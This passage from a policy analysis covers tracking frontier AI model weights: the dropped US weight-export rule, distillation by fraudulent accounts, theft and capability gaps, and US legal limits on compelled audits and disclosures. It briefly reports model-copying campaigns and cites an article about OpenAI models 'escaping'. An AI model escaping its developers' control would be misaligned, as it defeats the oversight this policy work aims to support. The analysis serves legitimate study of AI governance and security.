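The rule exempted open-weight models. It covered closed models built on them only if the added training came to more than 25% of the total or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. (For any model above 10^26 operations, the 25% figure is higher.) For example, if a company added 4 × 10^25 operations to an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26, the result would be exempt, because the added training would be 21% of the new total. Adding 6 × 10^25 would raise the share to 29%, and the rule would apply. A quarter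 of the new total equals a third of the original, so the 25% threshold is equivalent to the EU's test for modified models.

BIS also tried to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, but it compared them by compute. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. That minimum can be very low. On Epoch AI's index of ability, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148 and xAI's closed Grok 4 scores 147, effectively a tie. Kimi K2.5 probably took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and Grok 4 took roughly 86 times as many, though that estimate is speculative. Under a literal reading, Grok 4's weights would have needed a licence even though anyone could download a model about as good. The exemption would have had no effect until matching the best open model took more than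 10^26 operations.

The rule would also have given the government little information about where weights were. A company that used the licence exemption to export chips had to get a certificate from the buyer and, for large volumes, send it to BIS. Neither duty applied to weights. BIS would have seen licence applications for the transfers it was likely to refuse, but it would not have seen thefts or exempt transfers between companies based in partner countries.

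#### Why the rule was dropped

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Industry and partner countries had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm had noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that dropping the rule opened up collaboration with countries the rule would have restricted. The weight control probably wasn't the main grievance. Perkins Coie estimated in early 2025 that its threshold of 10^26 operations was about double what the most advanced models had used, so the control affected no existing model, while the chip limits would have had an immediate effect.

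The rule's legal status then remained unclear for 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still in effect. A developer that sent covered weights abroad without a licence that spring may therefore have broken the rule, even though the department was not enforcing it.

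BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The new rule controls chips and access to them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters need a licence to send hardware to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 760 high-end chips, using Perkins Coie's conversion for the old rule. Nothing has replaced the control on weights. The government can still act against a single model, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but developers have no general rule on when they may send weights abroad.

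### Copying a model by questioning it

A common objection to tracking is that a rival doesn't need the weights, because it can question a model and train its own on the answers. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect this, and a House bill would have the government consider sanctions against those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

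Stealing the weights gives a thief the whole model at once. Distillation is less useful, because the copier has to pay to train its own model and learns only what the original's answers reveal. The developer may also notice the questions and close the copier's accounts.

Outsiders also can't query a model that its developer hasn't released. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was "an even more capable pre-release model" than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A rival that wanted that model in July would have needed its weights, or at least access to OpenAI's systems. Distillation is therefore a good reason not to spend heavily on tracking a model that is already on sale, but a poor reason to leave unreleased models untracked. If companies get better at preventing distillation, stealing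 weights will become more attractive.

### What the register holds and who fills it in

A central list of every building that stores frontier weights would be very useful to a spy, which is a good reason not to compile one. The government could instead hold each developer's name, an emergency contact and the hash of each model version. A thief can't reconstruct the weights from a hash. The addresses would stay in the developer's own registry, as they do under the EU Code, and officials could ask for them after an incident. This would delay officials by a few hours in an emergency, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

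Questions about ownership suit companies better than collaborations. Suppose five universities and some volunteers train a model together and intend to publish it. Officials would learn nothing useful from a form like Illinois's, which covers who owns the developer. They would learn more by asking who can copy the weights, and each site could name one person responsible for them. That wouldn't work if every volunteer held a full copy, but the largest known training run spread over many sites used only about 0.5% of 10^26 operations, so the problem is still hypothetical at current thresholds.

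Supporters of open models may also fear that registration would lead to a ban. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A tracking duty that ends on publication would not prohibit open weights, but, perversely, a developer that wants to avoid the duty could do so by publishing the weights. Only a check before publication would address this problem.

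Keeping a list of copies is cheap, so the objection about small firms applies mainly to costlier duties, such as protecting those copies. ynet reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. A start-up with a year's cash might not survive such a delay. Requiring licences for transfers could also hit small developers harder, because they rent servers and so have to put their weights on another company's machines, while a large developer can move them between its own data centres.

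A government could avoid most of this by covering only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and are more capable than anything available to download, since few small firms have such a model. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the large developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

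### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The most serious objection is that open-weight models soon catch up. If anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later, guarding the original delays access by only those months. Recent estimates of the gap differ by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two estimates from 2026, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the British government's figure.

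| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, but the open-weight models in its comparison matched closed models from before the large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated the overall gap at about three months in October 2025, so that gap has grown slightly, if anything.

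A delay of a few months can matter a great deal. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April so that selected companies could strengthen their defences before a wider release. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees put the cost of removing such a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. The restriction had given defenders about five months. If a thief had copied Mythos Preview's weights in April, defenders would have lost that time, perhaps without knowing it.

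The useful warning from a reported theft is roughly

warning = gap + time before release − time to notice − time to report

Suppose a thief takes a model with advanced hacking skills two months before its release, and open-weight models match it six months after the release. If the developer notices the theft after three months and reports it within three days, officials have almost five months in which the stolen copy is still unusually dangerous. Now suppose a thief takes an ordinary model on its release day, and open-weight models match it four months later. If the developer takes five months to notice, the report comes too late to be of much use. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would give officials 12 more days, while better monitoring could give them months.

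With gaps of this size, a light form of tracking looks justified for unreleased models and for released ones whose dangerous abilities no downloadable model can match. Developers would keep their own registries, tell the government who is responsible for the weights, and report any theft within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. Requiring a licence for every transfer is much harder to justify for a lead of a few months.

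If the gap fell to a month, even light tracking would achieve little, because a developer might take longer than that to notice a theft. Heavier controls would make more sense if the gap grew to a year or more. That could happen if China stopped publishing its best models, and the House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to them. Governments would need to measure the gap separately for each danger, because these estimates cover hacking and general ability but not help with biological weapons, where the gap could be quite different.

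## Legal obstacles to compelled audits and reports

A government needs legal authority to make developers report a stolen model within 72 hours. In the United States, it must also respect constitutional limits on compelling companies to speak, searching their premises and disclosing their trade secrets. No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory audit of a frontier AI developer, so lawyers have to argue from cases about hotels, pesticides, coal and carbon emissions.

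### Whether a president could act without Congress

President Biden's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act. Section 705 allows the president to inspect companies' premises, demand reports and require record-keeping when this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

That wording provides the best argument for requiring compute and weight reports without a new statute. The armed forces buy AI, so a president can plausibly ask which companies are able to build it, how much computing power they have, and whether a foreign state could steal what they build. The burden would also be small, since BIS expected at most 15 companies to report.

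Opponents can argue that Congress wrote the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise commercial products. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), they also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political importance. Requiring 15 companies to file a quarterly form probably isn't such a power, but continuously supervising how they test and release models might be.

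A rule requiring regular reports on training compute and model weights would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. A rule requiring private audits probably wouldn't, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials inspect a company but doesn't mention making it hire an auditor. The public would also learn little from the reports, since the section restricts publication of confidential answers. Rules made under the Act may not last, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and a new president can withdraw the rules, as Trump did with Biden's order.

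### Reporting facts and publishing opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and whether a law survives a challenge depends largely on how strictly a judge applies it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

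The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. Under this standard, a government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements of this kind if they reasonably relate to its interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

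In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that standard to a California law because the law's subject was controversial. The law made pregnancy centres tell patients about state services, including abortion. Lower courts have since struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, two chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute. Experts disagree at least as much about AI catastrophes, so a law that made developers print a warning about them would be hard to defend.

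The state AI laws require each developer to describe its own safety plan rather than repeat a warning dictated by the state, which makes them closer to the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). That California law made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked the reporting requirement under strict scrutiny, though it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. The companies would have filed the reports with the state's attorney general, who would have published them, so having companies file with an official is not enough to protect a law from being blocked.

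The most recent authority is the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws, which the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). It applied intermediate scrutiny because investors use this information.

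The judges applied strict scrutiny to two other duties and found both probably unconstitutional. The first was to report the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers. The second was to report the financial risks that climate change poses to the company, which would have required it to predict future laws and lawsuits and make value judgements on a contested subject. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026). The table applies these cases to AI.

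| What a developer must disclose | Nearest comparison | Prospects in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Its training compute | A company's own emissions | Good |
| Where it keeps its weights | A company's own emissions | Good, if the list stays confidential |
| What its customers do with their copies | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Poor |
| Its existing safety framework | Existing content policies | Fairly good |
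| Its forecast of catastrophic risk | The climate-risk report | Poor, if it must publish the forecast |
| A verifier's view that benefits outweigh risks | The climate-risk report | Poor, if the developer must publish it |

A state could reply that a forecast about a product on sale helps customers more directly than a forecast about the climate. But the Ninth Circuit has also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their own products posed to children, because it required them to "opine" on harmful content. The comparison isn't exact, since that law also touched on which content a service should carry, and assessing a model's ability to help with a weapon raises less of a censorship problem.

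Legislators can avoid much of the difficulty by changing who publishes. A developer could send its risk forecast to a regulator in confidence, as California already requires for models used internally. The auditor could publish an audit summary, as the New York bills propose, or the government could. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court suggested that California could inform women through its own publicity campaign. Illinois and New York are in other circuits, whose judges may follow the Ninth Circuit but don't have to.

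#### xAI's case against California

The first court test involving AI companies concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues.

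Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people compare models before choosing one, and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, since the state hadn't yet shown that it needed so much disclosure.

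xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, nevertheless sided with the state, arguing in a brief described in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments need substantial leeway to require factual disclosures about products. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, and its judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A win for California would make a compute-reporting law safer. It would do less for compulsory risk forecasts, which the summaries don't contain.

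### Inspections without a warrant

Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show it on demand because officers could arrest owners who refused, without first giving them a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

The government needs less process to inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries, but the Court in *Patel* counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. Developers can argue that AI lacks their long history of regulation. The government's best answer is that the Court declined to add hotels partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare. Developers would find it difficult to argue the same about a model that might help make a weapon.

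A duty to file written reports raises few legal problems. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand information if the demand is within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant, and a demand for a compute total meets all three conditions. A company can't refuse on the ground that the answer might incriminate it, because the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't cover corporations.

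Visits to data centres are harder to compel. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) requires workplace-safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner objects. They can get one without suspecting a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Shavit's scheme for checking randomly chosen chips would suit such a warrant well.

These limits can also apply to a private auditor. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied them to private railways that tested their staff under federal rules, and a court might treat an IVO that reports to the government the same way. The FRONTIER Act's fines would then be legally vulnerable. A judge would hear the company's objection, because the Attorney General would have to sue to collect the fines, but a developer that refused access for 30 days and lost could owe $30 million. Congress could fix this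 problem by suspending the fines while a judge considers a prompt objection.

### Secrets as property

The government must pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public.

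Whether Monsanto had a takings claim depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, so using or revealing that data could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the data might become public and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides.

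AI developers can argue that they get nothing in return for the information they must disclose, because they don't need a licence to sell a model. Two cases give this argument some support. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which a government can demand something in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies hand over ingredient lists that the state could publish.

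The audit laws address trade-secret objections well, because they let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. An auditor who reads a secret under a duty of confidentiality doesn't destroy its value, and a compute total or a file's hash reveals little about how to build the model. The US House of Representatives text also exempts IVO reports in the government's hands from freedom-of-information requests. Developers must also send the Under Secretary unredacted versions of the other documents they publish, but the text has no such exemption for these, so they would depend on the general exemption for trade secrets.

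xAI made a property claim against AB 2013 too, calling it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him, and hadn't alleged that its own data or cleaning methods were distinctive. A developer that wants to resist an audit on this ground will have to identify the particular secret at risk.

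### How much power a private verifier may hold

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set working hours for competing companies. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved them. A private body may therefore help regulate a company if public officials keep control. The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private administrator helps run.

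This rule poses little risk to the Illinois auditor, because the auditor only gives an opinion. An IVO is also fairly safe under the current text of the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary would approve its methods and could revoke its licence, and only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model.

Opponents would probably attack the standard of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because it is so open-ended that the verifier's own methods could decide the result. Supporters could respond that an official has to approve those methods first. Congress must also give that official an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court hasn't since 1935 struck down a law for giving a public agency too much discretion.

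The danger would grow if the Under Secretary made an IVO's corrections binding. If an IVO told the company with the biology exam to lower its danger threshold from 90% to 70%, and the company faced a daily fine until it did, a private firm would in effect have written a rule for the company. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the brokers' private regulator probably couldn't expel a member before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. Letting companies appeal to the Under Secretary before any correction took effect would deal with the same problem here.

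### Federal attempts to displace state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department announced the task force on 9 January 2026. Possible grounds for a challenge include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal law, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). Neither the order nor the task force can cancel a state law. Congress displaced state rules on airlines by statute, and the administration is trying to get a similar result through the courts, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026).

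The department first tried this in Colorado. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over a state law against discrimination by AI systems, and the department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes both complaints. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports. Nobody appears to have brought a similar suit over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois Act.

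The discrimination argument wouldn't work against those laws, which don't concern discrimination. xAI's other complaint, that Colorado was regulating conduct all over the country, could apply to them. A developer in San Francisco will have to hire an auditor because of a law passed in Illinois. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig farming that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A challenger would need to show that the Illinois law favours local companies or burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state's residents. The challenger would also struggle to show a conflict with federal law, since the federal testing scheme is voluntary.

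#### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress can displace state laws, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would do so. Under it, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure of catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as targets. A state could argue that duties already in force aren't "new", though the sponsors' explanation would count against that argument.

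The clause covers every AI developer, but the federal duties cover only some. Suppose a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, has $600 million in yearly revenue, and spent $800 million on AI in the past three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the company falls below the bill's $1 billion spending test, so the clause would remove its state audit duty without a federal one replacing it. There would also be a gap in time, because the clause would take effect on enactment and the federal audits would begin a year later.

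The clause would leave some state powers in place. California's new auditor laws mostly regulate auditors, so the clause probably doesn't cover them. States could still protect children, enforce general laws such as those on negligence, and set rules for their own purchases. California could therefore refuse to buy a model unless its developer had passed an audit.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's updated version would still let states do more, though Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The updated version would displace only "less stringent" state laws, and judges would have to decide what that means. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only of incidents that injured someone. That law would have a stricter deadline than the bill's 72 hours but much narrower coverage.

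The argument for one federal rule is that developers could otherwise face a separate audit under each of fifty state laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in September that the company prefers federal requirements, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and security, according to MLex. Congress could get most of the benefit of a single rule by requiring states to accept a federal audit that covers the same requirements as their own.

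### Who pays when an audit was wrong

An auditor might approve a model that later causes a disaster. Under *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York case about accountants, careless auditors generally don't owe damages to every stranger who lost money by relying on their report. But courts are more willing to hold safety inspectors liable when their carelessness leads to physical injury. Victims could therefore sue a compliance auditor in Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't protect its own compliance auditors from such claims either.

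Licensed IVOs would get far more protection. Victims of a catastrophe could sue one only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from an IVO that had lied about the model. The bill sets no fine for a dishonest IVO, though the IVO would risk losing its licence and perhaps being prosecuted under the general law against lying to federal officials.

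Supporters of the immunity can argue that nobody would accept a $1 million fee for a risk of owing $10 trillion. That is a good reason to limit liability, but not to remove it for carelessness. Congress could cap it at, say, ten times the fee, or $10 million. An IVO could insure against that amount and would still have a reason to check its work.

Developers would get no immunity, and passing an audit wouldn't decide a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. A developer could pass its audit and still lose if a court found that a reasonable company would have done more. A critical audit could badly hurt the developer in court, because victims could use the report to show that it knew about the weakness. This risk gives developers a reason to fix what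 auditors find, but also to keep audits narrow.

### Developers abroad

The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that put models on the EU market, and most of them must appoint a representative there. Like EU companies, foreign companies can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, including for ignoring a request for information or refusing access for testing.

The Commission could have trouble collecting fines from American companies, because American courts traditionally don't enforce other countries' penalties. It would have to rely on a company's European assets and the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. The Commission therefore has considerable power over Google but very little over a laboratory with no European business.

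American law has a similar limit. Under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and a general mention of foreign commerce isn't enough. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". It would probably cover a Chinese developer's sales of model access to Americans, but a court might not apply it to a model the developer trained in Shanghai for Chinese customers.

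Even where the law applies, an auditor may be unable to carry out the audit. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer that publishes its weights for free may also have no American assets to seize. The United States could pressure American companies that host the model, or use its control over chips, as the abandoned export rule on weights did. Illinois has no export controls, so it could do little more than win a judgment against such a developer and try to collect.
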